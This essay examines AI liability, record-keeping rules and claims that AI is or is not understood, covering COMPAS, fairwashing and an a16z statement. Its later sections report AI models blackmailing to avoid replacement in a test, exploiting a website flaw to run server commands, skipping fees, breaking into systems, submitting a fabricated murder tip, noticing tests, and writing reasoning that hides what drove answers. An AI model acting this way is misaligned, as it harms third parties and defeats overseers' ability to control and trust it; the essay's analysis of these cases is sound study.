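In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In Grimshaw v. Ford, the jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown fuel tanks leaking at around 20 miles an hour, and that the company could have made the Pinto safer for a few dollars per car. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld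 the result in 1981.

In the Ford Pinto case, the crash tests allowed the jury to find that Ford had known about the danger and consciously disregarded it, which punitive damages required. People often remember the case for a Ford memo that weighed the value of burned drivers' lives against the cost of a repair. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the jury never saw the memo. Ford had written it for regulators, and it was about cars that roll over.

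Companies can learn from the case to fix the dangers they find, but also to be careful about finding them, or at least about putting them in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a guide for businesses from the legal website FindLaw that leans towards the second lesson. The guide describes an engineer who notices a possible design flaw and emails his supervisor, thinking he is being helpful. His email may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". Instagram's lawyers followed the same logic when they removed data from the presentation on teenagers' safety.

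The advice not to write down worries is sensible for each company but bad for everyone else. An engineer who can't write down a worry will struggle to get it fixed, and the next engineer won't know about it. Casper and colleagues argue that governments can reverse the incentive by making the records compulsory and letting courts and the public examine them. Developers would have to document, among other things, their risk assessments, their plans for reducing risks and what they learn after release. A company could then no longer protect itself by keeping no records, because that would break the law. It would also have a reason to respond to dangers in ways that would look good to a judge reading the records.

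They also suggest letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would help with the weakness in the "should have known" standard. If three other developers had tested for a flaw and found it, a fourth would have trouble claiming that no reasonable company would have looked. In early 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed, including the EU, China and the United States, gave courts this power.

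Casper and colleagues think uncertainty about AI is a reason to hurry with rules on what developers must record, since the records would reduce the uncertainty. They accept that it can be a reason to delay rules on what developers may build. They answer the objection that the paperwork would be a burden by saying that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of it.

A company could comply with record-keeping rules by running shallow tests and writing bland reports, drafted by the same lawyers who used to advise against written records. Compulsory records therefore work best if the law also specifies some of the tests. Europe's product liability directive gives such requirements some force, because a court presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Its preamble mentions products that lack the legally required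 means to log their own operation.

### Liability for what nobody intended

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while taking a test. The European product liability directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under it and a maker isn't liable for a product that it hasn't put on the market or into service. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid growing argument over who is responsible for harm that agents do during testing. Parliament is divided over whether to try again. A Green member who supports doing so said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative"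 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The wording may change. As described, if a developer made the usual excuse that it never meant the agent to do this and can't explain why it did, it would be admitting that the action was unintended, which is one of the things the victim needs to establish. Its better argument would be that somebody did intend the action, such as the user who gave the instructions, and it would need good records to prove that.

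Other American proposals would leave more room for arguments about knowledge. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Whether a company has met such a duty usually depends on what a reasonable company would have known. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October on the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

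Liability without fault removes most of the reward for not knowing, and in the earlier testing example it was enough to make the company test. It also affects how widely a company uses a model. Even a carefully tested agent will sometimes do damage. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays nothing for that damage, so it can ignore the risk when deciding whether to deploy the agent in hospitals or banks. A developer that has to pay may hold the agent back until it understands the agent better. Critics object that some useful products would arrive late or never, and that small companies would pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

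The threat also works only on companies that can pay. In the same testing example, a company with only 50 to lose would expect to pay 10 if it didn't test and 11 if it did, so it would go back to not testing. The worst AI accidents people fear could cost more than any developer owns. Compulsory insurance would help, partly because an insurer with its own money at stake would want to see the test results before setting a price.

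## Secrecy and mystery presented as technical limits

Most people with a complaint about an AI system write to the company, a regulator or a newspaper rather than sue, and the company may reply that nobody can really explain what such systems do. This reply can help the company even outside court. People may stop asking questions, or they may blame the machine instead of whoever decided to use it. Some may be impressed, since a product that its makers can't explain sounds powerful.

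### Kroll's argument that opacity is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued that people accept this reply too easily, because they can understand a system without tracing its inner workings. He borrowed two terms from logic. An intensional definition of a set gives a rule, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a computer system comes from its design: what the system is for, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and what tests they ran. Extensional understanding comes from recording what goes in, what comes out and what happens to people as a result.

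Kroll imagined a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A reviewer who knows that the model uses clothing can reject it without following its arithmetic, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

His best argument is that anyone who chooses to use a system has decided that it is good enough. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model either had reasons for that decision, which it can tell people, or had none, which Kroll would call malpractice. Advertising companies, he noted, find it hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. They still spend heavily on the systems that choose the advertisements, because they measure clicks and know that the systems are profitable. In his view, calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". We hold doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee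 everything either.

Kroll was writing four years before ChatGPT, and his examples are mostly systems built for one task. A bank can check a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later repaid. A general-purpose language model has no single task to check it against, and an agent may meet situations unlike any in its tests. Kroll pointed out that aircraft makers give strong safety guarantees even though aircraft are complex. But aircraft designers start from properties that must always hold and build towards them, whereas training gives a language model many behaviours that nobody specified. He also went too far in claiming that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained". Researchers can examine every weight in an open model, but in 2026 they still can't explain most of what large models do.

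Kroll's argument is therefore stronger against organisations that deploy AI than against those that develop it. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to read scans has given the model a purpose and can measure how well it serves that purpose.

### Enchanted determinism

In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford examine why people would trust a system to judge others when its makers admit they can't explain it. The title refers to a way of talking about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, that presents it as magical and beyond current science but also able to detect real patterns in people's identities, emotions and character. Campolo and Crawford argue that presenting a system as magical shields its makers from having to account for it, while its apparent accuracy gives others a reason to use it.

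One of their examples is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a program to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. When shown a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski suggested that it might be detecting the effects of hormones before birth. Three other researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses or make-up and in the angle at which they took selfies. The program may have detected little more than these differences. People who believed it had a mysterious ability to read faces would have been less likely to check for them.

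Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk like this. They don't measure whether such talk leads anyone to buy more or ask less.

### COMPAS and the case of Eric Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin gives as an example of secrecy. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

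Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, saying that he could check the answers that had gone into the score and that the score had not determined his sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges that the company does not disclose the weights. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

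Two years later Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested how much the secret was worth, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They used the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which journalists at ProPublica had obtained. About 45 per cent of these people were arrested again within two years, so someone who always predicted "no" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. COMPAS was right 65.4 per cent of the time. Dressel and Farid then used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, in a standard formula:

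probability of rearrest = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × age + c × convictions))

Dressel and Farid chose a, b and c to fit some of the defendants, then tested the formula on the rest. The formula, which a judge could work out on a pocket calculator, was right 66.8 per cent of the time. They also recruited people online with no particular training and gave them a short description of each defendant. On a sample of 1,000 defendants, the majority opinion was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2 per cent of the time.

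This shows that the court in Florida would have lost no accuracy by using a formula that everybody could read, though it doesn't prove that COMPAS uses a similar one. Northpointe, by then called equivant, objected that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 pieces of information, when its risk score used only six. In defending its product, the company also told people that its secret formula was simpler than they had thought.

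Outsiders learned about the program's error profile too. Kroll cites ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He adds that this follows mathematically if the groups have different arrest rates and a score has to mean the same risk for everyone. To see why, suppose that 60 per cent of the people a program flags in either group are later rearrested. (The figures are invented.)

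| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is nearly three times as likely to get one. Researchers could find such a disparity and work out its source without Northpointe's weights. But their studies could not show how much Loomis's age had counted against him, or whether the program had calculated his score correctly.

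Northpointe benefited from its secrecy, since it kept its formula private and Wisconsin's courts kept using COMPAS. It said that the formula was its property, and never claimed that COMPAS was beyond human understanding. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can benefit from secrecy, but it is no evidence that a company benefited from pretending not to understand its own system.

### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

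Companies that build large language models say they don't fully understand their products. The best-known example in Salvaggio's essay is Anthropic's blackmail test. Salvaggio credits the company with describing the test openly and does not accuse it of feigning surprise at the result. He directs most of his criticism at excited journalists and at an industry he thinks is fond of myths.

The system card that Anthropic published with the model supports much of what he says about the set-up. The testers had told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They deliberately left it no way to improve its chances of survival except blackmail. When it had other options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them.

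In some runs the model made no threats, and the card gives other reasons to doubt Salvaggio's statement that it "inevitably" produced them. The model made threats more often when the emails implied that its replacement had different values. Earlier models resorted to blackmail less often, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Something about how Anthropic had trained this model made a difference, and nobody could identify it by reading the prompt.

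Anthropic might have been able to find out more at the time. It called the assessment a pilot and said it had not used most of the interpretability tools it expected to matter in later assessments. Axios reported that the company did not know why the model had done this, but that was partly because it had not yet investigated thoroughly.

Anthropic returned to the problem a year after the test, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The company now believes that the blackmail threats originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). This explanation is mildly convenient for Anthropic because other people wrote the text, although Anthropic chose to train on it.

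In October 2025 Anthropic stopped publishing full results from its blackmail scenarios. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its explanation from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. That is a genuine technical limit, but the company could still have published the figures with the same warning and let readers judge them.

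Salvaggio thinks that mystery sells AI because, without awe, a product that its makers can't control is just "a shoddy system". He also cites a suggestion by NiemanLab, a journalism site, that Anthropic may have publicised a similar test to make its model look more capable, though NiemanLab called this only one possible reason. The system card would be an unusual advertisement, because it includes the opinion of Apollo Research, an outside testing group, that Anthropic should not deploy the early version Apollo had tested, even internally. Anthropic replied that this version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, but said it had since largely fixed the problem.

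### Amodei's case for admitting ignorance

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own models, and that this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". To remedy it, he set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability research able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and urged other companies and universities to put more people on the work. He also favoured light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. An executive who relied on mystery to sell his product would have little reason to fund research to dispel it.

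Saying such things also has drawbacks. Amodei noted that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do great harm, and out of decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, such as mortgages. A cautious customer can quote his essay as a reason not to buy, and a politician who wants stricter rules can quote it too, as can a regulator such as the FTC in its inquiry into AI companies.

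People with no model to sell agree with Amodei that AI systems are poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned and about a hundred experts published in January 2025 with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, concluded that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models operate. Jacob Hilton is more pessimistic about current understanding than Amodei is anywhere in his essay. Even Salvaggio grants that Amodei was right about this.

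The essay partly served Amodei's interests. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially with customers who need explanations. A company that is ahead in this research benefits when buyers worry about opacity, so his word alone should count for less than an ordinary confession. But many independent researchers say the same thing, so nobody has to rely on his word.

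Salvaggio's more useful point is that a true statement about neurons can easily obscure things that are not mysterious. Companies know what data they trained a model on, what hidden instructions they give it and how they judge its answers. He quotes Sam Altman's remark that we don't understand people's brains neuron by neuron either, yet we can ask people to explain their thinking. Salvaggio more or less agrees, but says that outsiders don't know which rules the models follow because companies have decided not to tell them. He doesn't give an example of a company that was asked for its training data and answered that nobody understands neural networks. The greater danger may be that listeners assume this explanation even when companies don't offer it.

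### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of actions Claude models took on real websites without being asked. One model couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's site, so it found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used that flaw to run commands on the server. Another queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

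The case that got the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for police tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the message in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

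Anthropic probably could not have known in advance that the model would invent a witness to a murder. The company said afterwards that the model seems to have been producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, but that this view may change.

It could more easily have foreseen that the model would submit forms. Its instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms in general, and a model performing tasks on random web pages is bound to come across some. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a careful reader of the instructions could have noticed this gap without knowing anything about the model's neurons.

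Anthropic could have known about the tip from 18 July, when the transcript recorded it. But the company had not read the transcript, and it found the tip only on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say that Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported their complaint that they had not heard about it for months. That is true, but the company didn't know either until the last nine or ten days of that period.

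*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered some transcripts it had missed and found a fourth break-in among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. At one a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

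Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company looked for the most serious cases first and turned to milder ones only after finding no more break-ins. This order was sensible, and it partly explains why a false tip went unnoticed. But Anthropic had also chosen to give models access to live websites before it could reliably monitor what they did there. It has since built a tool that blocked every case in the October report when tested on them, though these were the easiest cases to catch because the company already knew about them. Still, if such a tool works, it does so without anyone having to understand why a model tries to fill in a form. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring is reliable.

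The October report also leaves out the names of most of the organisations involved, because they asked Anthropic not to name them and because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. Those seem good reasons, but they don't explain the other omissions that Rijo lists: how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it reviewed and in what share of runs the models misbehaved. The share matters because one false tip in a hundred runs would be far more worrying than one in ten million. The review was not finished, so any figures would have been provisional, but the company could have published them with that caveat.

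Anthropic did not claim in either report that the models' behaviour was a mystery. It attributed the four break-ins partly to a misconfiguration that had connected Claude to the internet when it was supposed to be offline. In October it described most of the models' behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The term is fair, but it does not explain the behaviour, and it draws attention to Claude's character and away from the people who wrote its instructions and left it unmonitored.

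### How good the evidence is for each gain

Experiments support the idea that people blame a company less when a machine does the harm. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for a bad result more easily than people who delegated it to another person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less angry about sexist hiring by an algorithm than by a manager, mainly because they doubted that an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to think the company legally liable. These studies are about automation, so they don't show that a company escapes more blame by also saying that nobody can explain the machine.

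Some evidence suggests that mystery attracts customers. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, because it seems magical to them. The same people tend to think AI is less capable, so wonder seems to attract them more than an impression of power does. The study participants were ordinary consumers, and a hospital's purchasing committee might well react differently.

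It is well documented that secrecy reduces scrutiny, as with COMPAS and with UnitedHealth's long refusal to disclose how its care-forecasting tool worked. It is harder to find a case in which a regulator or journalist gave up because a company said its model could not be explained. The idea that mystery raises a company's value to investors is also an inference. Investors have put large sums into AI companies that say they don't understand their models, but those companies also had fast-growing sales and improving models. Salvaggio cites no memo, sales figure or former employee to show that anyone is feigning bafflement, and Amodei would have published much the same essay if he simply believed what he wrote.

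## What companies and investors gain from saying that AI is understood

A company that sells AI to customers such as hospitals and banks usually does better to say that it understands its product, because a hospital's purchasing committee or a bank's compliance department has to be able to defend what it buys. Ordinary consumers, though, may like AI more when it seems magical.

### Customers, regulators and investors

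American law rewards some companies for making software whose recommendations doctors can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. (Programs that analyse scans don't qualify.) Exemption saves the company the time and money needed for clearance, so the company has a strong reason to say that doctors can check its program's recommendations, and also a reason to build the program that way.

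Lenders, who must give applicants the reasons for a refusal, will pay for software that supplies those reasons. Companies that admit their systems are opaque can also attract unwelcome attention from lawmakers. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes a US Senate roadmap for AI policy, which said that black boxes may raise questions about whether companies that have them are obeying existing laws.

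A company can profit from both claims at once by saying that its competitors' systems are opaque and its own is not. WRAL TechWire (2023) reported that Mike Capps went to a closed Senate forum to argue for alternatives to neural networks. Capps heads Howso, an AI company that sells one. Cynthia Rudin, an academic computer scientist who cites the courts' reoffending tool as an example of needless secrecy, made a very similar case to the senators, so Capps's financial interest is a poor reason to dismiss his argument.

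Investors want to know whether a company can fix its product when it fails, and whether regulators will let it keep selling. Some also fund work on understanding AI, and in April 2025 they put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. It is harder to show that any company has raised its value by exaggerating how well it understands its models. But investors also make claims about AI, and one investor made the best-documented overstatement so far.

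### The Andreessen Horowitz statements

In a letter to a state senator, the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Some of these developers make open-source models, which anyone can download, so rules that restricted such models would cost the firm money.

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, held an inquiry into large language models and called for evidence between July and September, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued in its submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, that academics depend on open-source models and that overbearing regulation could hand the West's lead to China.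 The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

The firm then used the same sentence in a letter to President Biden objecting to parts of his executive order on AI. McNamara (2023) described the letter in *Open Source AI* on 3 November and said he had signed it. The other signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) places the letter before the Lords submission, but the inquiry's dates suggest that the submission came first.

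Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign to stop the development of much more powerful AI, add that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists a statement from Casado, and *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) dates the forum to 6 December 2023. Jared Kaplan also gave a statement. He co-founded Anthropic, whose researchers were then working on the problem that Casado's firm had called resolved.

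The firm didn't say which advancements it meant. The most likely candidate is Anthropic's 2023 work with sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic published it in October, after the Lords' call for evidence had closed, and the model it studied had only one layer. In a project the same year, OpenAI had found hardly any of a language model's neurons interpretable.

The sentence also confuses two kinds of opacity. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's deliberate secrecy about them, but a trained person still can't tell from the weights why the model reached a conclusion. In July 2026 the firm signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which makes the more modest claim that open-weight AI can help mitigate risk.

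Neel Nanda, who worked on the problem at Google DeepMind, called the statement "massively against the scientific consensus" and said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Both researchers might gain from calling their own problem unsolved, but the published results supported them.

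Casado later conceded, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the claim "clearly incorrect", but added that the issue didn't matter much to him. Lovely and a co-author complained in *Lies and deception* (2024) that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after withdrawing it. The firm did not reply to their questions. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

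The blogger Scott Alexander, in a post preserved in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, thought that the firm either didn't know the basics of a field it was investing in or was "committing perjury". (Perjury is the wrong word, because witnesses don't normally swear to written evidence for a Lords committee.) Carmack's admission suggests a third possibility, that hardly anyone checked the sentence. It also shows that a list of signatures can be weak evidence for a claim. The letter's famous signers could not be counted as separate experts vouching for the sentence, since at least one of them had not read the letter carefully.

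No document made public so far shows that whoever wrote the sentence knew it was false, so the evidence doesn't prove a lie. Bias is easier to argue for, because the firm made other mistakes in the same direction. Lovely and his co-author list several from its campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill on the risks of the largest models. For instance, the firm said developers would have to prove that their models couldn't possibly be used for certain dangerous purposes, when the bill required only "reasonable assurance". The firm rejected some of the criticism. It defended its warning that start-up founders could face criminal liability by pointing out that the bill would have made developers describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury.

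It isn't clear that the claim persuaded anyone in power. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) says the committee thought the British government had come to focus too much on a narrow view of AI safety, which must have pleased the firm. The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Horowitz made a similar complaint in an interview with Axios (2024), calling parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture." But the committee could have reached both conclusions without believing that anyone had made AI models transparent.

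### Casado's argument for waiting

A year after the letter to Biden, Casado gave a different reason not to pass new laws in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He proposed that governments concentrate on AI's "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. The early internet had created such risks, including worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. He argued that the policies developed over decades for computer systems already apply to AI, and that lawmakers should go beyond them only once they understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems.

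He thought the discussion of those risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. He recalled that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example.

This doesn't contradict the firm's 2023 claim, which was about the mechanism inside a model. The later claim is about how much harm models will add to the world, and someone can understand the mechanism fully without knowing that. Casado had also withdrawn the first claim before he made the second.

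Still, in 2023 the firm said that rules were unnecessary because AI was understood, and in 2024 Casado said that they were premature because its risks were not yet understood. The conclusion may have come before the reasons. More charitably, he may take existing law as the default and expect anyone who wants more to show a need for it, in which case either argument is a reason to leave the law as it is. Many people with no money in AI think this way. Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

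If nobody yet understands AI's marginal risks, it's too early for him to say in his essay that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". He cites self-driving cars and computer systems that diagnose better than doctors, but a good driving record is little evidence of whether a language model will help someone attack a power grid.

The more serious difficulty is where the evidence would come from. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. a16z campaigned against the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In its letter to the senator behind the bill, a16z objected that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. It added that company officers would have to swear to the size of harms that nobody could state precisely, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the lists useless.

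Those objections are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the firm's statement from the year before. An executive who could follow a model's logic would still have to guess how people might use it, but she would have far less to guess about. If lawmakers have to wait for evidence that developers don't have to collect, they may wait a long time. The compulsory records that Casper and colleagues propose would avoid this problem. Some evidence has also emerged by accident, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

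### How an explanation can reassure without being true

The firm's claim was about AI in general, but companies more often explain a particular model, and people may trust the model because of the explanation even if it is false. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* (2020). They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then explained it in different ways to people who knew about such decisions. One explanation mentioned race and gender, while another replaced them with other facts about the defendants that correlated with them. People who saw the second explanation were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model as people who saw the first.

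In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a company could produce such explanations on demand. They gave the name fairwashing to the practice of making an unfair model look as if it respects ethical values. Suppose that a group of rejected applicants sues a company whose model favours men. The company runs the model on their cases and records its decisions. A program then searches through short lists of rules, such as "if the applicant has a degree and works full time, approve; otherwise refuse", and scores each one:

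score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the model reach different decisions. Unfairness can be measured as the difference between the approval rates of men and women. A lower score is better, so the company can raise β to get a fairer-looking list and λ to get a shorter one. It then picks the list that agrees with the model most often among those that look fair enough, and tells the court that this is how its model works, while the real model continues to make the decisions.

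Aïvodji and his colleagues tried this on two sets of real records: US census data, from which a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the data on Broward County defendants that Dressel and Farid also used. The chosen list of rules agreed with the model in about 91 per cent of the census cases and about 75 per cent of the Broward ones. In both, it was roughly half as unfair as the model it was meant to explain.

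Agreement of 91 per cent sounds reassuring, but even higher agreement can hide serious discrimination. Suppose that a lender has 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. (The figures are invented.) Its model approves 450 of the first group, or 50 per cent, and 30 of the second, or 30 per cent. Now take a list of rules that copies every one of these decisions except that it approves 20 more people from the minority. The list approves half of each group, so it looks perfectly fair. It disagrees with the model about only 20 applicants in 1,000, so the lender can truthfully say that its explanation is 98 per cent accurate. In general,

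smallest disagreement needed = gap in approval rates × smaller group's share of applicants

which here is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The smaller the group that a model mistreats, the more accurate a misleading explanation can be. A real list may not get this close, because it also has to be short. But an honest lender could fool itself in the same way, by choosing a simple list with 98 per cent agreement and never checking who the other 2 per cent are.

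Later studies disagree somewhat about how easily an outsider could catch this. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and three colleagues found that misleading lists also worked on people outside the original group, and even for models other than the one they were made for. Testing an explanation on new cases may therefore not show that it is misleading. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a more promising test, which compares how the explanation and the model disagree in each group. In the lender's case, the list matches all the decisions about the majority but only 80 per cent of those about the minority, and every mismatch is a refusal that the list shows as an approval. In the study, such differences between groups were much larger for fairwashed explanations than for honest ones, even when the company knew about the test and tried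 to get round it.

To run this test, an auditor needs the model's real decisions and each person's group. But an auditor who has those can compare the approval rates directly, without looking at the explanation. The explanation is most dangerous to people who have no other evidence. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), compared these people to a guest turned away by a nightclub bouncer, who can blame her shoes whatever his real reason is. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that nobody can detect such a lie from a single decision and the reason given for it.

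These studies show that a company could get away with fairwashing. None of them caught one doing it.

### Explanations as a selling point

Language models can write out their reasoning, and some companies present this to cautious customers as an explanation of the model's answers. In June 2025 the French company Mistral released a model called Magistral and told customers in law, finance, healthcare and government that "every conclusion can be traced back through its logical steps", and that this met their compliance requirements.

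That is fair in the sense that a reader can check whether the written steps support the conclusion, just as one can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. But a lender that has to give an applicant the real reasons for a refusal needs to know whether those steps led the model to its decision. Mistral's technical paper, *Magistral* (2025), reports the model's results on tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. In training, the company rewarded correct answers, the right format, a suitable length and reasoning in the user's language. A model could earn these rewards with written steps that had little to do with how it reached its answers.

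Researchers at Anthropic had tested this on other models that spring, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and in the reasoning of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent of the time. They didn't test Magistral, which may have done better or worse. A bank that bought Magistral for its traceable reasoning would have wanted Mistral to run a similar test.

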